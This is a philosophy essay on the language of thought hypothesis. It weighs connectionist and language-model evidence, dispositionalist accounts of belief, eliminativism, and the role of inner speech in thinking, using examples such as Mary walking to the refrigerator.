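A network can do something sensible with a sentence without first retrieving the names in it. A defender of Fodor might object that it has to retrieve them, and that there would then be a token of John. But multiplying the matrix for "John loves Mary" by a fixed matrix, with 0.96 and 0.28 in the top row and 0.28 and −0.96 in the bottom row, gives exactly the matrix for "Mary loves John", and the pair (1, 1) doesn't appear at any stage. The fixed matrix depends only on the two position vectors, so it will swap agent and patient whoever they are.

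That example uses conveniently chosen numbers. In *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations* (1990), Chalmers tried the idea on a network that had to develop its own representations. It learned to compress short sentences such as "John loves Michael" into a code, a fixed-length list of numbers, and to expand the code back into words. Chalmers then trained a second network, which never received any words, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive, "Michael is loved by John". To check whether it had learned a general operation or had memorised pairs of codes, he tested it on active sentences left out of its training and used the first network to expand its answers. It could produce correct passives for these new sentences too.

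The sentences came from a tiny vocabulary and there was only one kind of transformation, so this was a demonstration and not a theory of human thought. Units in the middle of the second network may also have recovered the names in some form. Still, the demonstration was an example of a process that depended on who did what to whom and operated on states without literal parts, which Fodor and McLaughlin's argument seemed to rule out.

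### What counts as implementation

Chalmers returned to the dilemma in 2023 and argued that networks like these do not implement Mentalese. "Implementation" has a fairly definite meaning in computer science. One algorithm implements another if it is a more detailed version that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a program for long multiplication might carry out each pencil-and-paper step as several steps on a chip.

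Chalmers denies that the most interesting networks implement any symbolic algorithm. They can combine representations, take them apart and perform something like logical inference, but these are a tiny fraction of the operations available on a distributed representation, and he thinks the others probably account for most of what such networks achieve. If a network were implementing a symbolic program, somebody could write that program directly and get the same performance. He takes the success of deep learning (the training of large networks with many layers) as strong evidence that this can't be done.

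Such networks would therefore fit only the representational version of the hypothesis. Chalmers adds that this would be true even if their representations had separate parts. Language models often represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of separate vectors, one for each word. But the models compute on the individual numbers in each vector, which usually mean nothing on their own.

Chalmers's conclusion that these networks are "never" implementations goes further than his evidence, which is largely that symbolic programs have not matched them so far. A network might follow a symbolic program closely on some tasks and depart from it on others. The argument also concerns artificial networks, so applying it to Mary requires evidence about brains.

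### Digital symbols and neural hardware

Piccinini uses that evidence to argue against the classical version of the hypothesis, which holds that mental sentences are strings of digits like those in an ordinary computer. A digit is a state that the machine treats as one of a few types, ignoring small physical variations. Any language of thought needs hardware that can process its sentences, and Mary's hardware is her nervous system. Piccinini believes that neuroscientists now know enough about nervous systems to rule out digital processing, so if Mary has a mental language, it must be nondigital.

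Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar had defended the crucial premise in 2013. Neurons communicate largely by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Piccinini and Bahar argued that a train of spikes only superficially resembles a string of ones and zeros, even though each spike either occurs or doesn't. The effect on the receiving neurons generally depends on the rate and timing of the spikes, which vary by degrees, and nobody has found a mechanism that divides a spike train into places with one digit in each. Piccinini rejects the popular argument that brains work in parallel while computers work serially, because the circuits of ordinary computers are massively parallel too.

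The natural reply is that all of this is about implementation. The voltages in a laptop also vary continuously, but that doesn't show that the laptop isn't digital, because the digits appear only in a description that ignores the small variations. Perhaps spikes implement Mentalese in the same way that voltages implement a spreadsheet.

Piccinini answers by adding a level to a well-known scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, which distinguishes the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Piccinini puts the architecture between the algorithm and the hardware. The architecture is the organised set of components that hold and process representations. (An earlier version of the scheme, by Marr and Tomaso Poggio, had included such a level.) An algorithm can run only on an architecture that suits it. The rule in the refrigerator machine needs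 places that keep a string unchanged until something uses it, a component that compares marks and another that copies them. A laptop has such components, and an engineer would find them by looking at how its transistors work together. If Mary runs the same sort of rule, her nervous system should have counterparts.

This seems a good answer to the general claim that facts about neurons are irrelevant. Fodor's theory is about the physical causes of Mary's walk, so physical evidence can't all be irrelevant to it. It is less clear that the evidence is already decisive, because digital symbols might be somewhere other than in spike trains. Adam King and the psychologist Randy Gallistel have argued that even insects need a memory that works like a computer's, and Gallistel has suggested that the symbols could be molecules inside neurons. Piccinini makes a strong case that nobody has found digital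 symbols in the brain, but a weaker one that there are none.

He accepts a modest version of the hypothesis, in which some neural representations in humans mirror part of the structure of natural language, and ordinary neural processes operate on them in ways that depend on their syntax and on many other features. He therefore rejects both the claim that only form matters and the claim about digits. He thinks the evidence supports a language of thought only for something close to the silent speech that people notice in themselves, which is much less than Fodor wanted. That evidence gives no reason to think that an animal that can't talk has Mentalese.

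### Editing a thought in a language model

No experimenter can reach into Mary's brain and move one word of a thought to a different place in the sentence. Something similar is possible with a language model. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks come to use tensor products even though nobody designed them to. (Smolensky is one of the researchers, so they were not neutral about the answer.)

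The researchers recorded the vectors that a trained network produced for a range of inputs, then fitted a formula to them. The formula multiplies each word or letter by its position and adds the results, as in the example of John and Mary, then stretches and rotates the sum to match the network's format. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

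McCoy and colleagues tested the method on four designs of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. A formula that recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list had an average accuracy of at least 0.973 for every combination of design and task. A formula that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did badly. That same formula did well on networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, so the method doesn't find structure in every network.

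They next applied the method to seven language models, using the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, which might be expected to combine information from the words before it. For complex sentences, a formula with positions based on word order fitted much better than one with grammatical positions. These vectors seem to store mainly the sequence of words, which is less than Fodor means by a sentence. The test also used a separate decoder to read the vectors, so it couldn't show whether the models themselves relied on them.

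In a more demanding experiment, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical transformation. This time they replaced the vectors for the changing parts of each problem at every layer with vectors computed from a formula, and let the model itself produce the answer. The best formula used positions specific to the task, such as "adjective that modifies the object". The model did almost as well with these substitutes as with its own vectors, and the largest gap on any task was 2.36%.

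They then edited single parts. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the contribution of the 3 and added the contribution an 8 would have made in the same place, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model continued as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such moves succeeded 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. In a further test on two of the grammatical tasks, edits usually worked when they followed the structure of the sentence but usually failed when they followed only word order.

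This matters for Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. Each edit changes all the numbers in a vector by precise amounts, and there is no spot in the vector where "polite" sits. Yet taking away "polite, modifying the object" affects the output much as deleting a word from a written sentence would. (Whether that is enough to make the word a cause is a further question.)

Another result suggests that the models represent words and positions separately. McCoy and colleagues fitted some formulas without certain combinations, such as any sentence with "scientist" as its subject, and then tested them on those combinations. The formulas did better than they could have if the models had used an unrelated code for every pairing of word and position. For GPT-OSS, this held on every task except arithmetic.

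The evidence favours the representational version of the hypothesis but bears much less on the computational one. The experimenters chose the positions themselves, and on the GPT-OSS tasks they used their own procedure to assign those positions to the words. The formula describes the state a network reaches, not how it gets there, and the network's ordinary machinery still turned that state into an answer. The average of 90.3% is also lower than one would expect from a true symbol system. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, a position Smolensky proposed in 1988.

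One odd result supports them. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and it reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly. Given the formula's imitations of those vectors, it got 96% right, though it had not been trained on any imitations. The most likely explanation is that the decoder had learned to use a structure that the real vectors have only roughly and the imitations have exactly.

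Structured representations may not be enough to make a network systematic. McCoy and colleagues discuss experiments from 2020 in which networks translated English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network could have structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn might still be right to infer structured thought from systematic thought, but structured thought would not guarantee systematic thought.

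### Learning rules and drawing inferences

A system could have structured thoughts without using their structure to reason. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) argues that if language models think at all, they do so only by association. The paper contrasts this with inference as the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum understand it, where a built-in rule applies to thoughts because of their form, as in the refrigerator machine. In association, one thought simply tends to bring on another. Gottlieb and colleagues propose to distinguish the two by what can change them, since only non-rational interventions can alter an association.

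The edits to GPT-OSS count somewhat against a simple form of this view. Moving "polite" leaves the same words in the sentence, so an association between the words wouldn't predict the change in the output. But a model might use structure to rearrange a sentence on request and still rely on association to pass from one belief to another.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared language models with people. In the original experiment, participants saw sets of coloured shapes and used feedback on their guesses to work out what a made-up word such as "wudsy" meant. The meaning was one of 112 rules, such as "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". The best existing account of people's answers was a program with a "probabilistic language of thought", which builds candidate rules from ready-made logical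 symbols and weighs them against the examples.

Loo and colleagues described the shapes in words and gave the same task to several language models. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, labelled 79.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 77.4% for people. After the researchers adjusted about 2% of its weights to match human answers, the model explained 84.8% of the variation in human answers on lists of objects it had not seen, more than the symbolic program did. When they adjusted it to give the correct answers instead, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation, so accuracy alone does not account for the close match.

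The match held for 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the adjustment, but not for rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, which require concepts that the other rules did not use. These results suggest that the model had learned something about the components of the rules, and not only tricks for particular rules.

Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that the model merely implements the symbolic program, because the model fits people better than the program does. It also seems to use different rules more often. Where the program would use "same colour as another object", GPT-4 described its rule as a long string of features joined by "and", "or" and "not". But the model could still implement a different symbolic program. Loo and colleagues accept they can't yet say whether the difference lies in the logical concepts or in the way the learner chooses between rules.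 Their result still weakens the argument that only a learner with built-in logical symbols could learn as people do.

Based on work of this kind, Griffiths and colleagues suggest more broadly that symbols describe the problems minds have to solve, while networks describe how minds solve them. Language models learn from systematic text that people wrote, so it is no accident if they become fairly systematic too. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a network could be systematic only by luck. Griffiths and colleagues add that symbolic systems also play a large part in human experience. It is harder to see how the explanation would extend to animals without language, if they also think systematically.

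### Messages between agents

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) presents an experiment as another challenge to the language of thought. Pairs of simulated agents moved around a five-by-five grid, and both had to be on the treasure's square at the same time. Each agent could send one of four signals at every step. Some pairs developed their own code during training, while others had to follow a fixed rule under which the signal showed the sender's rough direction from the treasure. Towards the end of training, pairs with their own code took 28.7 steps on average and pairs with the fixed rule took 43.2. Zhang concludes that the agents' native way of thinking is not language-like, and that the fixed rule forced them to translate.

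Going from 43.2 steps to 28.7 is a reduction of about 34%, not the "50.5% fewer steps" that Zhang reports at one point. Zhang also gives the agents' own code an entropy (a measure of how varied the signals are) of 2.6 bits, but the maximum for four signals is 2. Zhang trained the two groups separately, so no pair ever switched from its own code to the fixed one, and the experiment didn't measure any loss of efficiency from translating between them.

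The task also did not require the agents to communicate. Each agent could see the treasure and its own position, and each started in a corner, at most eight moves from any square. An agent that walked to the treasure and waited would have done far better than either group. The difference between 28.7 and 43.2 probably reflects how well two sets of poorly trained networks had learned to use an extra input.

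Even a flawless version of the experiment would provide little evidence about Mentalese. Both groups used four discrete signals with no grammar, so neither code was more language-like. More importantly, the signals passed between agents, whereas Mentalese is supposed to operate within a single agent. Mary might think in perfectly structured inner sentences and still have trouble directing a friend to the refrigerator if she could use only four whistles with preassigned meanings.

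## Beliefs as patterns of behaviour, not inner sentences

Some philosophers think that believing there is juice in the refrigerator consists in being disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Mary, who believes this, would go to the refrigerator if she were thirsty, would say yes if somebody asked her whether there was any juice, and would be surprised to find none. Something in her brain must give her these dispositions, but on this view it needn't be a sentence about juice, or any one thing. Fodor and most of his critics in neural network research assume instead that her belief is a particular state inside her, though they disagree about how the brain processes it.

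### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consult a rule and then apply it. On that idea, a good chess player goes over the maxims of the game in her head before she moves. But consulting maxims is also something a person can do well or badly, since she may know hundreds of them and has to pick one that suits the position. If she could do that intelligently only by consulting another maxim, about how to pick maxims, she would need yet another to apply that one, and so on, and she would never move a piece. So she must be able to act intelligently at some point without first consulting a maxim.

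The refrigerator machine avoids this regress because its circuits carry out its rule, which isn't written in any of its three boxes. If an engineer wrote the rule into the belief box as another string of marks, the machine would need a second rule for using such strings. Fodor can therefore accept Ryle's argument. It shows that a thinker must follow some rules without representing them, but it doesn't settle whether Mary has a sentence about juice in her head.

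### A chess program and its queen

Dennett made a more direct objection in his 1977 review of Fodor's book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He had heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". This could happen if, for example, a program preferred positions in which its pieces can reach many squares. It would then tend to bring out its queen, which can reach the most. Dennett saw no reason to expect human beliefs to correspond any more closely to what is in the head.

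Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a process uses from the rules by which it uses them. The chess program has to represent the positions of the pieces, because it computes its moves from them. It never consults a rule about bringing out the queen, so the theory doesn't predict that it explicitly represents one. Fodor's principle of no intentional causation without explicit representation applies to a rule only when consulting it is one of the events that produce the behaviour.

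This seems right about some human cases. Suppose Anna brings her queen out early because she read in a book that she should, and Ben does so because he likes moves that threaten something. If both learned that the book was a hoax, Anna would probably change her play and Ben wouldn't. A natural explanation is that Anna stored the advice and uses it, whereas Ben only plays as if he had.

But many ordinary beliefs look more like Ben's case. Mary crosses the kitchen without wondering whether the floor will hold her. Most people would say that she believes it will, and that she would have stayed where she was if she had believed otherwise. Fodor could say that she has no sentence about the floor and that her brain's routine for walking is simply built for floors that hold. But if he can reclassify any belief this way whenever nobody finds a sentence for it, no example could count against his principle.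 He needs an independent way to tell which beliefs Mary has stored. He did not claim to be analysing everyday talk about belief, so he can allow that some everyday beliefs fall outside his theory. But if most of them do, the theory explains much less of what people do than it first seemed to.

### Mixed belief

A professor might sincerely say that the races are equally intelligent, know the evidence and argue for her view well. Yet she might be more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when a white student does, and slower to ask Black students for help with a hard problem. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that it isn't quite right to say that people like her believe the races are equally intelligent, or that they don't.

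The professor's case fits the account that Schwitzgebel (2012) gives in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*. He says that having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. Some of these are dispositions to behave, as Ryle emphasised. Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise, and to enter related mental states, for example by drawing the obvious conclusions. These dispositions hold only if other things are equal, so Mary still believes that there is juice in the refrigerator if she is asleep or has a reason to lie about it. The match also comes in degrees. What the professor says and argues fits the stereotype for believing in equality, but what she expects of her students does not. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described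 all this, there is no further question about what she really believes.

He compares attitudes to personality traits. A man might talk freely with his friends and hardly at all with strangers. Nobody would expect a brain scan to reveal that he was an extravert underneath, because being an extravert just is enjoying parties, talking a lot, taking the lead and so on.

Schwitzgebel tests the account with two imaginary cases. In one, a future brain scanner finds the Mentalese sentence GIRAFFES ARE BORN SIX FEET TALL in Andi's belief box, but Andi would guess three feet and be astonished to hear the truth from a zookeeper. It seems wrong to say that she believes the sentence. This case is a weak objection to Fodor, because a sentence is in the belief box only if it plays the role of a belief, and Andi's doesn't. In the other case, aliens trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleased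 when they do, and plan how to get more. People would happily say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold, even if they knew nothing about what is inside the aliens. Fodor could predict that the aliens will turn out to have inner sentences. But if they turned out not to, it would be strange to conclude that they had never valued molybdenum.

### Which sentence sent Mary to the kitchen

If inner sentences caused Mary to walk to the refrigerator, it is hard to say which ones. She believes that there is juice in the refrigerator, that there is orange juice in the refrigerator door, that there is probably at least half a carton left, and that there is something to drink in the usual place. A sentence with any of these meanings would explain the walk. If the sentences could vary in nine details, with ten options for each, there would be a billion candidates.

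In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. He finds it implausible that there is an exact answer, even an unknown one, to the question of which sentences caused the action. *Industrial Grade Realism about Beliefs* (2019) criticises the assumption that a rational action comes from retrieving one specific set of beliefs and desires rather than another with almost the same content. The dispositionalist doesn't need that assumption. Mary's dispositions fit all the descriptions more or less well, just as several different sketches can be fair likenesses of one face.

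Fodor's defenders could answer that Mary stored one or two of these sentences and would work out the others if somebody asked. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, give a similar answer to a puzzle about the number of planets. They predict that, other things being equal, somebody who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than to agree that there are eight, because she has to infer the former. This is the sort of independent test that Fodor's principle needs. But a slower answer would also fit other theories, since people may find unfamiliar sentences harder to read.

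### What the dispositions leave unexplained

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also explain the professor differently. They think people keep their beliefs in separate stores, so their beliefs can contradict one another. On their account, the professor has stored both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, and she uses the first when she speaks or plans and the second when she reacts without thinking. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel.

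Schwitzgebel asked whether saying that somebody believes both a claim and its negation adds anything except confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it describes how that person's mind is organised. That is a good answer if psychologists can predict which situations will bring out which belief. If they can only assign the professor's behaviour to one store or the other after seeing it, they have added little to Schwitzgebel's description.

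Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions select the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of people's beliefs about the task. Only the belief about the negative instruction contains NOT, so a person given that instruction has to translate SPADE into NOT A DIAMOND AND NOT A HEART before she can use it. A dispositionalist could say that believing the negative instruction partly consists in being disposed to sort slowly, but that doesn't explain why people sort slowly.

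The experiment suggests that the form of a representation can affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about belief in general. The sorters had just received an instruction in English and may have been repeating it silently, so the NOT that slowed them down could have been an English word. A belief that somebody has held for years and never puts into words might work differently.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's most general objection is about causes. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it, and some feature of the glass has to make it give way. Similarly, they argue, Mary's dispositions can't make her go to the kitchen unless some state inside her also plays a causal role. If that state is neural, they doubt that people who share a belief also share any neural feature that would support a general law. If it is psychological, they think it has to be a representation,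 and then the dispositionalist has conceded the point. Schwitzgebel could deny that beliefs cause anything, but he accepts that people use beliefs as premises in reasoning, which seems to be a causal process.

The step from "psychological" to "representation" is too quick, since many of the networks that Chalmers describes compute with units that don't stand for anything on their own. Schwitzgebel's answer is that he isn't committed to any account of the machinery. *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016) argues that cognitive science is too unsettled for philosophers to commit themselves to inner representations as the basis of belief. If scientists ever identified the structure that a person has if and only if she believes that her daughter is at school, he would give up dispositionalism. This is a reasonable position for somebody who wants to know what it takes to count as a believer.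 It doesn't answer somebody who wants to know what moved Mary's legs, and the card-sorting experiment was meant to help with the second question. (Antony (2023), in *Never not the best*, also argues that Schwitzgebel's account is inadequate, and defends the older arguments for Mentalese.)

### Alice's two reasons

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) point out that on the everyday view of the mind, a person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do at her office, and also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is there. She might go only to see her assistant, even if her desire to send e-mail might have been enough to make her go otherwise. The everyday view treats beliefs in the same way. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that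 the hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either fact that the butler is lying about where he spent the night, but there is supposed to be a fact about which one he actually used.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that people ordinarily think of beliefs as states that have meanings, that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that can act separately. They call this combination propositional modularity. The refrigerator machine has it, because one string in the belief box can match the rule while another sits unused. Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network that they thought didn't have it.

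Their Network A had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each of 16 sentences as a pattern of ones and zeros and trained the network to give an output above 0.9 for the true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for the false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It learned all 16. It also correctly classified two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

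The network stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. The code for "Dogs have fur" turns on eight inputs, and "Dogs have paws" turns on six of those eight. Signals from both sentences then pass through the same four middle units. Changing a weight to alter one answer would therefore tend to disturb others. Ramsey and colleagues also trained a Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of these differences was the new belief about fish. They say it makes no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur was active when either network answered a question.

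Critics suggested several places where the separate beliefs might be. One is the pattern of activity in Network A's four middle units when it receives "Dogs have fur". But that pattern lasts only while the network is dealing with the sentence, and people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else. Another is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this disposition lasts long enough but can't act separately, because the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions. They admit that a network might store its beliefs separately in some way that nobody has noticed, and that this would seriously threaten their argument. McCoy and colleagues' edits to language models don't show that beliefs are stored separately, since they changed temporary patterns of activity and not the weights where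 long-term information is stored.

A more basic problem with the example is that Network A goes straight from a question to an answer and never uses one belief to reach another. Clouseau does reason from one belief to another, and we can ask which belief he used only because he had two routes to the same conclusion. To show that networks can't have separable causes, Ramsey and colleagues would need a network that reasons from stored beliefs and still gives no sign of which it used.

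### If the networks are right

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like Network A, and the network is a theory of thinking and not just of the hardware underneath, then beliefs as ordinarily conceived do not exist. That conclusion is called eliminativism about belief. In 1990 they thought it was too early to say whether such networks were good models of memory. Critics doubted that the networks could scale up, and observed that Henry can learn that his car keys are in the refrigerator if somebody tells him, whereas the network needs retraining to learn a new fact. Neither objection counts against the conditional. Someone certain that beliefs exist can even use it to argue that the networks are wrong, which is why Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like it.

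The conditional still needs an argument, because people can be badly wrong about something that exists. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus didn't show that there were no planets. By contrast, chemists concluded that there was no such thing as phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release. Ramsey and colleagues treat beliefs like phlogiston, because nothing in Network A resembles a separate, active state with the meaning "dogs have fur". They admit that there is no measure of how much two things must differ for this conclusion to follow, so it is a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up much of the everyday theory and still say that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information.

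Others deny that the everyday theory implies anything about the structure of the brain. According to Bogdan (2015), commonsense psychology is a social practice for sharing and using information about other people, and doesn't presuppose any particular mental architecture. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares the case with quantum physics, which doesn't vindicate our ordinary conception of tables but doesn't imply that there are no tables. Schwitzgebel's account also allows a creature with a brain like Network A to have beliefs, as long as it acts, feels and reasons in the right ways.

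Alice's case is harder for him than Mary's. Sending e-mail and talking to an assistant are quite different reasons, and people care which of them was Alice's, whereas it may be silly to ask whether Mary went because of the juice in the refrigerator or the juice in the refrigerator door. Alice's dispositions may not settle which reason she acted on. Whichever it was, she would have kept going to see her assistant if she had heard on the way that the e-mail system was down, and she might have kept going to send her e-mail if she had heard that her assistant had gone home. She may have been planning what to say to him as she walked, but she could have done that even if she was going because of the e-mail. A dispositionalist has to find some subtler difference in what she would do or feel, or accept that sometimes there is no fact about which reason a person acted on.

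## Thinking in a natural language

On her way to the office, Alice might have said to herself, silently and in English, "I'd better go and talk to him". If those words helped to get her there, an English sentence was one of the causes of her walk. Fodor thought the thinking itself happened in Mentalese, an inner language that nobody learns to speak. Others think people do at least some of their thinking in English, or in whatever language they have learned, but they disagree about how much.

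Sellars's followers make the strongest claim. According to Piccinini, philosophers such as Robert Brandom and John McDowell hold that people can have propositional thoughts only because they acquire a natural language. On this view, before Mary could talk, she could want juice and reach for it, but she couldn't think that it was in the refrigerator. In 2002, Peter Carruthers made the narrower claim that the mind has separate systems for different subjects, such as places and people, and that sentences in inner speech combine information from these systems. Vygotsky's idea that people use inner speech to direct their attention and carry out their plans requires neither claim, and even Fodor could accept it.

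### Talking to oneself

Young children often talk aloud when nobody is listening. Piaget thought they did this because they hadn't yet learned to take a listener into account, and that they grew out of it. Vygotsky thought they were using speech to control themselves. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, gives the example of a child who learns to tie her shoes with a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme can help her remember the order of the steps, look at the right part of the lace and keep going until the knot holds. Vygotsky believed that children later mutter such instructions and finally run through them in silence.

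In 1998 Clark described several ways words could help a brain that is good at recognising patterns but not at much else. A label draws attention to the features that matter in a cluttered scene. A plan in words saves a person from working out what to do at every step. People can also hold a sentence in mind and revise it, as they do when they silently compose an answer to a hard question.

A child who uses a rhyme to tie her laces need not be thinking about them in English. The rhyme could help even if she first had to translate every line into Mentalese. Vygotsky's idea therefore allows an English sentence to cause action without being a thought.

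Buckner reports that self-directed speech peaks earlier in children who score higher on intelligence tests, and that people use it more when a task is harder. These findings suggest that self-directed speech is more than a sign of immaturity. But they are correlations. Bright children may do everything earlier, and a hard task might make people talk to themselves without the talking helping.

### Which corner

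Carruthers's claim is easier to test, because it implies that people who can't use inner speech should be unable to combine certain kinds of information. In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson published an experiment that seemed to show this. They showed adults an object being hidden in a corner of a small rectangular room with one blue wall and three white ones. They then turned each person around until they were disoriented, and asked them to find the object. Each corner of the room has the same shape as the one diagonally opposite. Someone who remembers that the object was where a long wall meets a short wall on its right can therefore narrow the search to two corners, but needs the blue wall to choose between them.

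Adults normally find this easy. In earlier experiments, rats and toddlers had searched the two matching corners about equally often, apparently ignoring the wall's colour. Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues had some adults repeat recorded speech as they listened to it, which is called verbal shadowing. These adults also divided their searches between the two corners. Others, who clapped along with a rhythm instead, still used the blue wall. Buckner describes a related finding that children's success at such tasks correlated with their ability to produce phrases such as "to the left of the blue wall".

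Carruthers took this to show that one system represents the shape of the room, another represents colours, and a person combines the two by forming a sentence such as "It's to the right of the blue wall". Somebody busy repeating other words can't form the sentence.

Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe tried to reproduce the experiment in 2008 and only partly succeeded. They got the original result when people had not been told what they would have to do, but not when people were given explicit instructions. A spatial task interfered with use of the blue wall at least as much as shadowing did. In a larger room, neither task stopped people from using it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a sentence can combine colour and shape, because a bigger room doesn't make it easier to form sentences while repeating somebody else's. More likely, both tasks took up attention, and people needed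 more of it to notice or remember the wall when the room was small and they had no warning.

### Accepting a sentence

Dennett denied that Mary needs an inner sentence about juice to believe that there is some. But his 1970s essay "How to Change Your Mind" distinguished beliefs from opinions, and opinions do involve sentences. Animals have beliefs, which vary in strength. A person has an opinion because she has committed herself to the truth of a sentence, and she can change it by making up her mind. On this view, the professor who says that the races are equally intelligent would sincerely hold that opinion, even if her surprise at a Black student's clever remark suggests that she believes otherwise.

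The philosopher Keith Frankish developed this distinction into a theory of two levels in *Mind and Supermind* (2004). The lower level, the basic mind, is non-conscious. Its beliefs come in degrees, and people form them without trying and without using language. The upper level, or "supermind", consists of conscious beliefs that people form deliberately, and its reasoning uses sentences of a natural language. To believe something at this level, a person has to accept it. Frankish takes this notion from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, for whom accepting a claim meant adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think.

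Suppose a housemate tells Mary that the juice has gone off. It looks fine, and Mary still half expects it to taste fine. On an account like Frankish's, the sentence could affect what she does as follows:

1. Mary says to herself "The juice has gone off" and accepts it. She is now committed to relying on it when she decides what to drink.
2. An hour later she is thirsty and starts towards the refrigerator out of habit. The sentence comes back to her.
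3. She puts it together with another sentence she accepts, "I don't drink things that have gone off", and concludes "I'll have water".
4. In her basic mind, she has a standing desire to honour her commitments. She also believes, non-consciously, that honouring them now means having water.
5. That desire and that belief cause her to turn on the tap.

The words in step 3 would not have moved Mary's arm without the desire in step 4, so we can reasonably ask whether the desire alone caused the movement. Carruthers has argued that on accounts like this one there are no beliefs, desires or decisions at the upper level. In his view, Mary hasn't decided anything when she silently says "I'll have water", because a real decision would settle what she does, and whether she turns on the tap still depends on what she wants at the lower level. Frankish replies that upper-level attitudes are "virtual" and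 consist partly of lower-level ones. On that view, the desire and belief in step 4 are part of Mary's decision rather than an addition to it.

The sentence Mary accepted can be a cause of what she does, whoever is right about what counts as a decision. Her desire to honour her commitments is the same whatever she has committed herself to, so it can't by itself explain why she chose water. If she had accepted "The tap water isn't safe" instead, the same desire would have led her to the juice. And if she had accepted the sentence about the juice but not cared about her commitments, she would probably have drunk the juice out of habit. Her action depends on both the desire and the sentence, just as the refrigerator machine needed something in both its desire box and its belief box.

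The sentence may not have to be in English. A bilingual Mary could have accepted it in French and turned on the same tap. Her housemate's warning might also have changed her basic beliefs directly, in which case she would have chosen water even if she had said nothing to herself, and her inner speech didn't cause the choice. The best cases for the theory are therefore those where someone accepts a sentence she doesn't believe.

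Frankish gives the example of a lawyer, Ally, who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent. Suppose she privately thinks he did it. Her beliefs about the crime would then give her no reason to look for another culprit. But she can reason from the premise that he is innocent to the conclusion that somebody else had a key, and go to question the caretaker. Presumably she keeps track of the premise with a sentence, since nothing in her view of the evidence would remind her of it. A defender of Mentalese could say that the sentence is in Mentalese, but people do seem to adopt such positions in natural language.

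The theory would also help answer Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that if human memory works like Network A, no belief can act separately from the others. According to Murphy's (2005) review of *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish agrees that conscious beliefs can act separately but denies that this implies anything about how the brain stores information. Mary can accept one sentence, reason from it and later reject it, even if everything she knows at the lower level is stored together in one set of weights. Similarly, Alice could have acted on the reason she put into words.

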